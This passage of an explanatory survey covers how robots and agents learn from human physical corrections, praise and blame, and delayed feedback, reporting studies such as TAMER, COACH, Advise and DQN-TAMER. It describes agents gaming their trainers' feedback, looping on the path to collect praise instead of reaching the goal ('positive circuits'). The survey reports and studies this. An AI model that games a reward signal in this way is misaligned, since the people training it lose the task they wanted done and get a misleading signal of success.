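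The effects are large, but the comparison was weak because an arm that can't learn needs pushing for as long as its path is wrong. All ten participants had technical backgrounds. In each task the robot had exactly one weight to fix, for a feature it already had. The study is good evidence that a robot can learn a single missing preference within seconds. It doesn't test the accidental tilt, because a robot with only one weight to learn can't attribute a push to the wrong feature.

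### One feature at a time

Accidents like the tilt are common. Real users don't give corrections that isolate what they want to change, according to the abstract of the researchers' second paper, reproduced in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It is hard to push down an arm with seven joints without also twisting it.

The second paper addresses this problem by assuming that each push is about a single feature. Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight in turn would shift its best path, then pick the weight whose shift best matches the push. That takes too long, so it picks the feature that the push changed most. In the example, closeness to the table changed by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.2, so the robot updates only the first weight, and its weights become (0.2, 0). Both low paths now score 0.12, so the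 robot has no reason to tilt the mug. The robot can update a different weight at each moment, so the person can still correct the tilt with the next push.

This rule can also pick the wrong feature. Suppose the person is clumsier and the intended path comes out as (0.4, 0.5). Uprightness has changed by 0.4 and closeness by 0.2, so the robot learns that the person likes a tilted mug and learns nothing about height.

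Losey and colleagues first compared the two updates in simulation. The simulated person wanted the coffee lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. Robots that updated every weight needed correcting during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for robots that updated one weight at a time. Much of the extra correction was needed to undo what the robot had learned about distance from the body, which the person had never meant to teach. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two updates did equally well.

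They then ran a second user study with 12 participants. In one task the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Every participant did both tasks with both updates. The researchers explained how each update worked but didn't tell anyone how to teach.

When both height and angle were wrong, updating one feature at a time was clearly better. The final weights were closer to the right ones, and so were the height and angle of the path the robot would have chosen with them. When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed. The robot that updated one feature at a time did better at leaving the angle alone, as intended, but its final path was significantly further from the right height than the path of the robot that updated everything (p < 0.001).

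Losey and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time learning helps in more complex teaching tasks. The clumsy push above suggests a more specific explanation, though the study doesn't test it. When a push changes the angle more than the height, the one-at-a-time robot learns nothing about height. If only the height needs fixing, the robot learns nothing useful from that push.

Across both tasks, one-at-a-time learning produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo things. But participants didn't push with significantly less force or for significantly less time, and there was no overall difference in how well the arm carried the cup during the trip. The benefit was mostly in what the robot had learned by the end, which would help more on later trips than on the current one.

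### Pushes that belong together

Both updates treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this goes badly wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag to go to the other side without being squashed or stretched, but can only push one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes the bag. The second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that considers only the first push concludes that the person doesn't mind squeezing the bag.

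The robot could instead wait until the person has finished and learn from the final trajectory, but then it learns too late to use the corrections during the task. The final trajectory may also be wrong in places, because only one arm moves at a time and this leaves the bag squeezed for some stretches.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K corrections under each candidate reward:

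D(θ) = Σ α^(K−i) · R(ξ_i; θ) − γ · Σ ‖a_i‖².

Here ξ_i is the path after the i-th correction and a_i is the force of that correction. α (not the learning rate above) makes older corrections count less, and γ (not the discount factor) sets how heavily effort is penalized. The score includes the intermediate paths because people won't usually crush the bag on the way to a good result. The effort term counts against any reward under which some pushes would have been pointless.

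The robot compares D(θ) with the best score that any sequence of K corrections could have achieved under the same θ, because some rewards give high scores to almost anything. Finding that best sequence is slow, because it means choosing both when and how to push. But the sequence depends only on the robot's initial plan and the candidate reward, so the robot can do the search before the task starts and store the results. During the task, it only has to score the pushes it receives.

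Nine people tried this with two real arms, five times each, and the robot had to pick the right reward out of three. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final trajectory, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time, so treating linked pushes as independent was no better than ignoring them. In a separate online test with 15 people and simulated robots, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two. The sequence method has the clearest advantage when people can't fix everything at once, but it requires someone to draw up a short list of candidate rewards in advance.

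### Learning without a list of features

So far the robot has known which features might matter. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey remove this requirement by replacing the weighted sum θ · Φ with a neural network that computes a reward directly from the robot's situation.

A network this flexible could explain one correction in countless ways, so it needs more comparisons to learn from than the person provides. Mehta and Losey generate them automatically. When someone corrects a stretch of the robot's path, the robot makes many slightly distorted copies of the corrected stretch. It then trains the network to score the correction above the original stretch and also above the distorted copies. If P(a ≻ b) is the probability, under the exponential choice rule, that a person prefers a to b, training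 minimises

−log P(ξ_c ≻ ξ_r) − average of log P(ξ_c ≻ ξ̃_c),

where ξ_r is now the original stretch, ξ_c the correction and ξ̃_c a distorted copy. If the network scores the correction and the original equally, P is 0.5 and the first term is 0.69. If it scores the correction two points higher, P rises to 0.88 and the term falls to 0.13.

The second term relies on a strong assumption, that the person's correction is better than nearly every path close to it. Coactive learning only assumes that the correction is better than the original path. Someone with a shaky hand would often violate the stronger assumption. However, the same method also works for full demonstrations, and a similar comparison works when people rank two runs, so one network can learn from corrections, demonstrations and rankings.

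Fifteen people taught a real robot arm using Mehta and Losey's method and three others that also started without features. Each group of five taught one task, such as carrying a cup close to the table or scooping and then pouring, and gave six pieces of feedback per method. Mehta and Losey's method had the lowest average regret on every task, though its lead over simple imitation wasn't significant on two of the three. The other methods included some that normally need a lot of data, so six pieces of feedback was a hard test for them.

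A comparison with feature-based methods is more informative about what the features are worth. Simulated people gave a real arm one demonstration and 19 corrections. One of the rivals was the coactive method. When the robots had all the relevant features, the neural network did no better than the coactive method on any of the three tasks, and on one task, keeping a cup upright, it did worse. When one feature was missing, the network did significantly better on two tasks. When all of them were missing, it won on all three. (A later section covers what feature-based robots do with corrections about a feature they lack.)

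*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* offers another reason to use a model more flexible than a weighted sum, even when the features are known. It uses 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm moving objects. The researchers assumed that people prefer the corrected path to the original, and used this assumption to train models to infer the person's intended goal. The error, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, was 1.70 with a weighted sum of features and 0.70 with a neural network. Comparing the two paths moment by moment instead of as wholes reduced the network's error to 0.07. However, these models learned from many people's corrections, while a robot in the middle of a task has only a few from one person.

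Flexibility also makes the robot slower to adapt. Mehta and Losey's robot retrains its network after each piece of feedback and uses the result on its next attempt, so it no longer corrects itself halfway through a trip. The method doesn't guarantee that what the robot learns is safe, either. Unless a designer limits where the arm can go and how fast, the robot could learn a path that swings towards the person.

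### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Some ambiguity comes from the push itself, regardless of how the robot uses it. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a push that moves the arm away from a laptop can also move it away from a table. The push also changes the arm's posture and the length of its path.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* avoids this problem by having the robot repeat the same movement while a person rearranges the scene, for instance by sliding the laptop out of the way, until the movement is acceptable. The robot's posture and path length don't change, so they can't be the reason for the edit. The researchers collect these edits in extended reality, where a person can also swap a full cup for an empty one to show that spilling is the concern.

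The robot learns from a series of scenes that run from bad to good. The simpler of the proposed models uses each object's position relative to the robot's hand and properties such as whether the object is open or fragile. Sliding a laptop left changes its relative position in the same way as moving the hand right, so the robot can learn from either.

In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models could learn this from corrections to the robot's motion, because every path that avoided one object also avoided the other. When the laptop was moved and the cup stayed in place, the simpler model learned to avoid the laptop. Two other models, which were more flexible and learned the relations between objects on their own, marked too large an area as off limits. These flexible models did better in a different test, in which the robot had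 to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. That test used corrections to the robot's motion, so it is evidence for the models, not for environment edits.

This kind of edit happens during a replay, so it can't correct a trip in progress and is better suited to working out what an earlier push meant. The researchers also made all the edits themselves, and they plan a user study to see when people would rather correct the scene than the robot.

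## Should an agent treat praise and blame as reward to maximise?

Pressing a "good" or "bad" button doesn't show the robot a better path, as a push does. The easiest way to learn from this feedback is to treat it as reward, as Cobot did, and try to maximise it. This works badly in most experiments with real trainers, because people use praise mainly to tell the agent what it got right.

Suppose the person presses "good" just after the robot has lowered the mug. There are at least three ways to read the press.

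| Reading | What "good" means | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent has earned a point | Looks for the behaviour that earns the most points over time |
| Label | That was the right action in that situation | Picks the action the person is most likely to call good |
| Comment | That was better than what the agent usually does | Takes that action more often than before |

All three lead to the same behaviour if the agent makes only one decision, but they differ when it takes many actions in a row.

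### Praise as a label

Knox and Stone built TAMER around the label reading. The agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in situation s. When feedback h arrives, the agent computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts the model to shrink it. It then takes the action with the highest prediction. (If the agent acts several times a second, it also has a credit assignment problem, which the next section covers.)

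TAMER never adds up future feedback, so in effect its discount factor is 0. Knox and Stone designed it this way because the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land in a bad spot knows that it will cause trouble later and can press "bad" straight away. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent might find out only when the game ends, and would then have to work out which of its many moves caused the problem.

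The model only has to rank the actions in the same order as the trainer does, even if it gets the size of the feedback wrong. The agent also needs little random experimentation. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the model predicts less and less feedback for it until another action has the highest prediction, and the agent tries that one.

Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The other learning programs in Knox and Stone's comparison had cleared five lines or fewer by then. Some of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

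TAMER learns which actions the trainer likes but not the goal they serve. If the situation changes, the trainer has to teach it again. An agent that looked further ahead might work out the goal and need less supervision, which is the main attraction of treating praise as reward.

### When a loop pays better than the goal

Knox and Stone noticed in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) that nearly all researchers who treated human feedback as reward had discounted the future heavily. Nobody had pointed out or explained this pattern before. Designers rarely use a discount factor below 0.9 with a programmed reward, but Cobot used 0.7 and two other systems used 0.75. Two more used 0.9, the bottom of the usual range. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so feedback one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

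Their explanation is a problem they call *positive circuits*. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One way leads to the goal in five steps, each of which earns +1, and then the run ends. The other way leads into a loop where the agent steps forward for +1 and back for −0.5, forever. With γ = 0.9, the two are worth

goal: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ = 4.1

loop: (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 2.9,

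so the agent heads for the goal. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 4.9 and the loop 25.4, so the agent walks in circles. The trainer has done nothing strange here. They praised every good step and scolded every bad one. To make the goal win at 0.99, they would have to give more than 22 points for the last step, and at γ = 1 no finite prize would be enough.

The problem gets worse if the agent can turn around on the path itself. One step from the goal, finishing earns 1 more point, but stepping back and then forward again forever is worth 2.1, even with γ = 0.9. With these numbers, the agent enters the goal only if γ is below about 0.82.

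Potential shaping, from the second section, can't create such a loop, because the agent loses any shaping reward it gained by the time it returns to where it started. Ordinary praise can, and people give it readily. Knox and Stone re-examined two earlier experiments in which 46 people had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more praise than blame overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Even people whose Tetris agents could hardly clear a line gave more praise than blame.

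They then took the feedback models learned from 19 of the car trainers and had a program maximise the feedback each model predicted, under a range of discount factors (γ). The car failed to reach the top, the worst possible result, with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet for every trainer, the car collected more predicted praise per run with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, so the program failed at the task because it was good at maximising praise.

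Those trainers had taught an agent that ignored future reward, and they might have given different feedback to one that didn't. So Knox and Stone ran a live version, in which 42 people trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006). The robots that never reached the water had received more praise, relative to blame, than those that did.

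In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's feedback contained at least one loop in which praise outweighed blame. Even among people who gave more blame than praise, half had created one. A trainer could avoid such loops by giving only blame, but the agent would then try to end the run as quickly as possible, whether by finishing the task or by crashing.

### Making the goal a gateway

Knox and Stone address this by making the task look endless to the agent. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and can keep earning praise, so it no longer loses future praise by finishing. In the fork example, the goal route now earns +1 per step forever.

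| Discount factor | Goal, then the run ends | Loop | Goal, then back to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 25.4 | 100 |

A generally cheerful trainer in effect adds the same bonus to every step. If no run ever ends, this raises the value of every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best.

When Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment this way with 107 people, the robots did about equally well at every discount factor γ below 1. The far-sighted robots had also learned more. Of the 19 robots that people had trained successfully with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten squares tested off the best route. When an obstacle blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

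So treating praise and blame as reward can work, and when it does, the agent needs less supervision. However, the robot in this maze could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move. In a large task, an agent can usually update only the values of situations close to its current one. When Knox and Stone restricted the robot in this way, the median number of steps before it first reached the water rose from 70 to 250.

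They suspect that praise is again the cause. Every square starts with a value of zero, and praise raises the value of the squares the robot has visited above that of the ones it hasn't. The robot therefore stays on squares it has already visited, and the trainer never gets to praise it near the goal.

An odd result from a later experiment fits this account of the loops. Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze and let runs end normally. The restricted robot now did better than the one that planned thoroughly, probably because it was worse at finding loops that brought in praise. They recommended that practical systems ignore future praise and that researchers keep working on far-sighted agents.

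### What people mean by praise

Perhaps these trainers were trying to set up good incentives but did it badly. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people think of feedback as an incentive at all.

In one study, 39 people helped train cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping in the garden. Each person saw 24 separate moves and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. They also said which combinations of scolding, praise, shocks and biscuits a dog would find worthwhile. Judged by these answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that would make walking in circles worthwhile for a dog. The result was much the same when the scale contained only physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits, or only words.

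People differed in what they labelled. One group of 15 people mostly praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if they were labelling the place rather than the move. An agent that assumes every "good" refers to the move would misread the second group.

In a further experiment, 180 people each taught one dog for ten simulated days. Some of the dogs maximised reward. Others treated feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind, and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence went into the house consistently. The reward-maximising dogs tended to go back and forth on the path collecting praise.

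The task could be taught with incentives, since a simulated teacher succeeded with every type of learner by rewarding the dog for entering the house and punishing it for going backwards or into the garden. But the human teachers didn't change their approach when a dog exploited them. They praised the reward-maximising dogs for the intermediate steps as much as they praised the others, and the ones that planned ahead got slightly more praise than the ones that learned by habit. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with another 180 people, using dogs that never made random moves.

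People seem to think about punishment in a similar way. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message.

### Combining labels with a reward the agent already has

Sometimes an agent has both a programmed reward and feedback from a person. A common way to combine them is *reward shaping*, which converts the person's "right" and "wrong" into points and adds them to the programmed reward. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) instead treats each "right" or "wrong" as direct evidence about which action is best.

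Their algorithm, called Advise, has one setting, C, which is the probability that a label is correct. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94, and a "right" and a "wrong" cancel out, giving 0.50. Each further "right" multiplies the odds by 4. With C = 0.5, labels carry no information, so the agent ignores them. C plays much the same role as the rationality parameter in the earlier sections.

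The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience. Suppose it is choosing between two actions and, from the programmed reward alone, estimates a 30% chance that the first is better. After one "right" for that action, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the chance rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. A single label matters less as the agent's own experience becomes more conclusive. With reward shaping, the designer has to decide how many points a label is worth and how quickly its influence should fade.

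Griffith and colleagues compared the methods on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, Advise learned faster than reward shaping in both games. When the teacher labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise was the best of four methods in Frogger, but reward shaping did slightly better in Pac-Man. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 situations, Advise still helped, while the other methods had almost no effect without retuning.

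The reward-shaping agent could also get stuck in loops when labels were infrequent or wrong. In Frogger, the researchers had to reduce the reward for each label to one point to prevent this. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost chased it away.

The simulated teacher suited Advise well, since its errors were random and it applied the same standard throughout. Real people may not do either.

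### Praise that depends on what came before

A label should depend only on the situation and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people also take the agent's recent behaviour into account. They told participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing forbidden squares. For two runs, a bad dog walked straight through the forbidden squares, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third run, every dog took the detour.

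The participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third run was identical in all three cases, but its average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad earlier, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The last two averages didn't differ significantly from each other, but both differed clearly from the first. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people took part.

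They propose that feedback resembles the *advantage function*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the long-run reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose the detour is worth 8, the shortest permitted route 10, and the route through the forbidden squares 2. If a dog takes the forbidden route 90% of the time and the detour otherwise, V = 2.6, so the detour's advantage is 8 − 2.6 = +5.4. If it takes the shortest permitted route 90% of the time and the detour otherwise, V = 9.8, so the detour's advantage is 8 − 9.8 = −1.8. Once the dog always takes the shortest permitted route, that route's advantage is 0, and the trainer can stop giving feedback.

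Their algorithm, COACH, uses such comments to change the policy directly. If w stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and π(s, a) for the probability that it picks action a, the update after feedback f is

w ← w + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is a learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in w that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, blame moves it the other way, and silence leaves it alone. Algorithms of this type, known as actor-critic methods, normally have to learn a "critic" that estimates the advantage. In COACH, the person is the critic.

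COACH and TAMER respond differently when praise tapers off. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many rapid presses of the reward button, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove off. In TAMER, the single press counted as a value of 1 for staying, much less than the earlier burst of presses had suggested, so the estimate for staying fell below the one for driving. With COACH, any praise for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

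COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that the trainer built up from earlier lessons. This is a useful demonstration of COACH but not a fair comparison with TAMER, because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used strategies that suit COACH.

People's comments don't match the advantage function exactly either. A dog that always takes the detour gains no advantage by taking it again, so the function predicts feedback of 0, but participants gave −18.3. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, a dog did the task perfectly for seven days in a row. The function again predicts 0, but praise for the steps along the way, though it fell over time, was still 0.43 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In both cases, people seem to have judged the action partly against the dog's habits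 and partly against what they ultimately wanted.

### Which reading suits which trainer?

A designer usually can't know in advance how somebody will give feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, looked for an algorithm that works with several styles: a true reward for each step, a 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the advantage. They show that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy when the trainer wants results soon, because it weights late feedback as heavily as early feedback. Their variant reduces the weight of later feedback by multiplying the feedback at step t by γ^t. They prove that it converges under all three styles, though possibly only to a policy that no small change would improve.

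The proof for right-or-wrong feedback adds up praise over an endless run. If the run and the praise both ended at the goal, positive circuits would reappear. In the fork example with γ = 0.99, a loop that alternately earned 1 and 0 would be worth 50, compared with 4.9 for reaching the goal. Advantage feedback is safer in this respect because habitual behaviour earns zero on average, even when the habit is a pleasant loop.

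When a person trains an agent live, there is fairly strong evidence that the agent should not maximise praise over a long horizon, at least when reaching the goal ends the run. The evidence is much weaker on whether the agent should treat praise as a label or as a comment. Treating it as a label has worked well with ordinary users and is easy to combine with a programmed reward. Treating it as a comment makes more sense if the trainer's standards rise as the agent improves, or if the trainer stops praising what the agent already does well, but the evidence that this works on a real robot comes from one expert trainer.

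Maximising praise becomes more reasonable if the task never ends and the agent can plan over all of it, as in the small maze. It is also less risky when each rating covers a complete piece of work, such as a single chatbot answer, because the agent can't collect more praise by putting off the end. (Chatbot ratings have other problems, which a later section discusses.)

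## How can an agent learn from feedback that comes late?

When a person presses "good" because a robot lowered a mug, the robot is already doing something else by the time it registers the press. If it credits that later action with the praise, it learns to repeat the wrong behavior.

Feedback can be late for three reasons. People take a fraction of a second to react. Someone supervising a robot may let a mistake build up before taking control. And some results appear only after the person has given feedback, as when a television that a chatbot recommended turns out to lack the feature the buyer wanted.

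An agent can allow for a person's reaction time by looking back through its recent actions. This isn't enough when the person takes over late, because the takeover shows how to recover from a mistake but not how to avoid it. It also isn't enough when the person gives a rating early, because the rating reflects what they expect, which may differ from what happens.

### Reaction time

People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. This delay matters more when the agent acts quickly. In Knox and Stone's experience, trainers can judge each action separately when several seconds pass between actions, but not when the agent acts several times a second. Their Tetris agent made less than one move per second, so TAMER could apply each piece of feedback to the latest move. Their simulated car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds,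 so the feedback could refer to any of several actions.

For fast tasks like this, TAMER divides the credit. The designer picks a probability distribution f for the delay between an action and the person's reaction. If a time step began a seconds before the press and ended b seconds before it, its share of the credit is

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = b to x = a,

which is the probability that the person was reacting to that step. The shares add up to 1.

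Suppose a person gives feedback at 2.0 seconds, each step lasts 0.2 seconds, and the delay is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. The person was then reacting to something between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds. Three steps fit into that interval, so each gets one third of the credit. The step from 1.8 to 2.0 seconds gets none, because nobody could have reacted to it yet. For the car, Knox and Stone assumed delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If feedback came just as a step ended, that step would get no credit, the one before it would get 25%, and the two before that would get 37.5% each.

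TAMER then compares the press with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for those steps, and adjusts its model to shrink the difference. Some of the credit always goes to actions the trainer didn't mean. Over many presses this error should mostly cancel out, because the action the trainer cares about keeps appearing in the window while the actions around it change. But if a useless movement always comes just before the good action, the agent can't tell which one the trainer was praising.

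The rough division worked well enough for the car. Nineteen people trained it, and over the first five runs their agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement learning program tuned for the task. After that, the two were about equal.

MacGlashan and colleagues' wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the typical delay spans about 6 to 24 decisions. COACH, their algorithm, handles this in two steps. It first skips back a fixed six decisions, or 0.198 seconds. It then uses an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent decisions in which older ones gradually fade. If g is the change that would make a given decision more likely, the updates are

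e ← λ · e + g (for the decision six steps ago)

w ← w + α · f · e,

where f is now the feedback, w and α mean the same as in COACH's basic update, and λ sets how slowly the trace fades. The robot kept two traces. An ordinary +1 or −1 used λ = 0.95, and a special +4 used λ = 0.9999.

| Time between decision and feedback | Weight with λ = 0.95 | Weight with λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
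| 0.8 seconds | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 seconds | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 1 minute | 0.00 | 0.83 |

The slow trace lets a trainer praise a whole sequence at once. The trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a single +4 for the trip. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. This was one of the two behaviours that TAMER failed to learn, since it credited only actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before each press. However, the slow trace also rewards any wrong turns the robot took on the way.

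### When the trainer waits to see what happens

TAMER's original model was too simple to learn from raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the agent sees only the screen. They also changed how the agent learns from each press. Where TAMER compares the press with one weighted average, Deep TAMER compares it with the prediction for each step separately, using the loss

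credit × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where h is the actual feedback and Ĥ(s, a) the predicted feedback.

Suppose three steps each get one third of the credit for a person's feedback. The agent predicted feedback of 3, 0 and 0 for them, and the person gives 1. The average prediction is 1, so TAMER's error is zero and it changes nothing. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the feedback separately, so it lowers the first and raises the other two. Warnell and colleagues think this better reflects what trainers mean, because trainers are judging individual actions.

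Deep TAMER also stores each feedback signal with the steps it might refer to, and learns from the stored signals repeatedly. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 frames, while the agent updated its network from stored feedback every 10 frames. This reuse matters because a neural network has many parameters to learn, and a person gives only about 1,000 signals in a 15-minute session.

Nine people trained a Bowling agent for 15 minutes each. After seven minutes, the agents scored higher on average than their trainers had, and by the end six of the nine trainers had agents that outplayed them. Agents using the original TAMER learned nothing useful in that time, probably because its model is simpler, so this comparison provides little evidence about how best to assign credit.

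In a small test with a bowling game, Warnell and colleagues compared two assumptions about the delay between an agent's action and the trainer's feedback, with nine people training under one and eight under the other. The first spread credit evenly over actions taken roughly 0.2 to 4 seconds before the feedback. The second used a bell-like curve suggested by Knox and Stone, which gives only about 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old. Agents learned better with the even window, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell, which took two to four seconds from the throw or spin that mattered. The even window gave more than half its credit to that period, while the curve gave it almost none.

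The right time window depends on what the trainer is waiting to see as well as on how fast they react. A wide window is safer when the designer doesn't know these things, but it makes it harder to tell which behavior the feedback was about. At about 20 frames per second, a 3.8-second window covers about 76 frames, and each gets little more than 1% of the credit.

Later systems still credit delayed feedback to earlier actions. *CREW* (2024) uses a credit window in a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, such as how hard to steer. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applies TAMER's delay weighting to feedback from the trainer's voice.

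### Feedback that is late and then stops

TAMER and Deep TAMER use predicted human feedback in place of any reward from the task, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its classification of these methods. An agent that relies on them has little to learn from once the trainer leaves. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combine human feedback with a programmed reward. Their agent trains one network, Q, to estimate future reward from the task and another, H, to predict the person's feedback. It picks the action with the highest value of

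α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · H(s, a).

Both weights start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01% per step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. The person guides the agent early on, and the programmed reward gradually becomes the main influence.

Arakawa and colleagues tested late feedback with a simulated observer who said only "good" or "bad", sometimes said nothing, and responded after a random delay. Feedback arrived in the same step 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. An agent that added each signal to the reward for its current step therefore credited the wrong step 70% of the time. In a small maze, this method beat an agent with no human feedback when there was no delay, but it lost that advantage when feedback was delayed.

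DQN-TAMER still learned faster, although it was built on the incorrect assumption that all three delays were equally likely. That is reassuring, but the assumption covered the right range of delays. The Bowling test suggests that a window does much more harm if it misses the relevant actions than if it has the wrong shape.

When the observer stopped giving feedback after 30 games, Deep TAMER stopped improving but DQN-TAMER kept improving. DQN-TAMER only helps if somebody can write down a task reward. In a demonstration, a small robot car learned from a person's facial expressions how to get through a maze, even though the software misread about 15% of them.

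### When the person takes over too late

A robot drifts off a path, and the person watching it grabs the controls just before it hits a tree. This shows the robot how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the path. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, point out that most methods for learning from takeovers assume the person steps in as soon as something goes wrong. In practice, people can step in late because they get distracted, because small errors may not be obvious until they add up, or because they come to trust the robot to fix its own mistakes as it improves.

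Late takeovers make worse training data, at least in a simulated test with a walking humanoid. Zhu and colleagues used HG-DAgger, which trains a policy to copy what the expert does while in control, and gave it equal amounts of expert data with different takeover delays. The policy's average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. The expert was a program, so its skill stayed the same and only the delay changed.

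A designer could try to fix this by treating everything shortly before a takeover as bad. With a long delay, however, "shortly before" has to cover many steps, and some of them were fine. Zhu and colleagues instead model why the person stepped in when they did. They assume that the person has a private cost c*(s, a) for each action and takes over when the total over the last w steps exceeds a *tolerance threshold*, α:

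c*(s, a) summed over the last w steps > α.

Suppose w = 30 and each step of drifting has a penalty of 0.1. An attentive person with α = 1 takes over after about 10 steps, and a less attentive one with α = 2 after about 20. Someone with α = 4 never reacts to the drift, because the penalties over 30 steps add up to only about 3. A sudden swerve with a penalty of 5 would make all three take over immediately.

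The robot can't observe the threshold, so it asks. After a takeover, or later when all the data is in, the person picks one of four labels:

| Label | The situation when the person took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent had made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | The agent would crash within 10 steps, had slowed down a lot, or had missed a clear chance to finish the task |
| 3 | The run would end without immediate help |
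| 4 | The agent had already crashed, or the person could no longer prevent it |

The labels are coarse because people are bad at estimating exact numbers. Each label measures how serious the situation had become, not how many seconds the person waited. Seriousness is easier for people to label, and it is also what the learning method needs.

The method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses the labels to compare stretches of behaviour. If one stretch ended in a takeover at threshold 3 and another had no takeover at threshold 2, the first was worse, because its cost must have been above 3 and the other's below 2. If the thresholds were 1 and 3 instead, the robot would know only that the first stretch's cost was above 1 and the other's was below 3. It couldn't rank them, so LfDI skips such pairs.

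LfDI learns a cost for each individual action from the pairs it can rank, using the exponential choice rule from the earlier sections. This also assigns credit, because an action that appears in bad stretches but rarely in good ones gets a high cost, while an action that is common in both does not.

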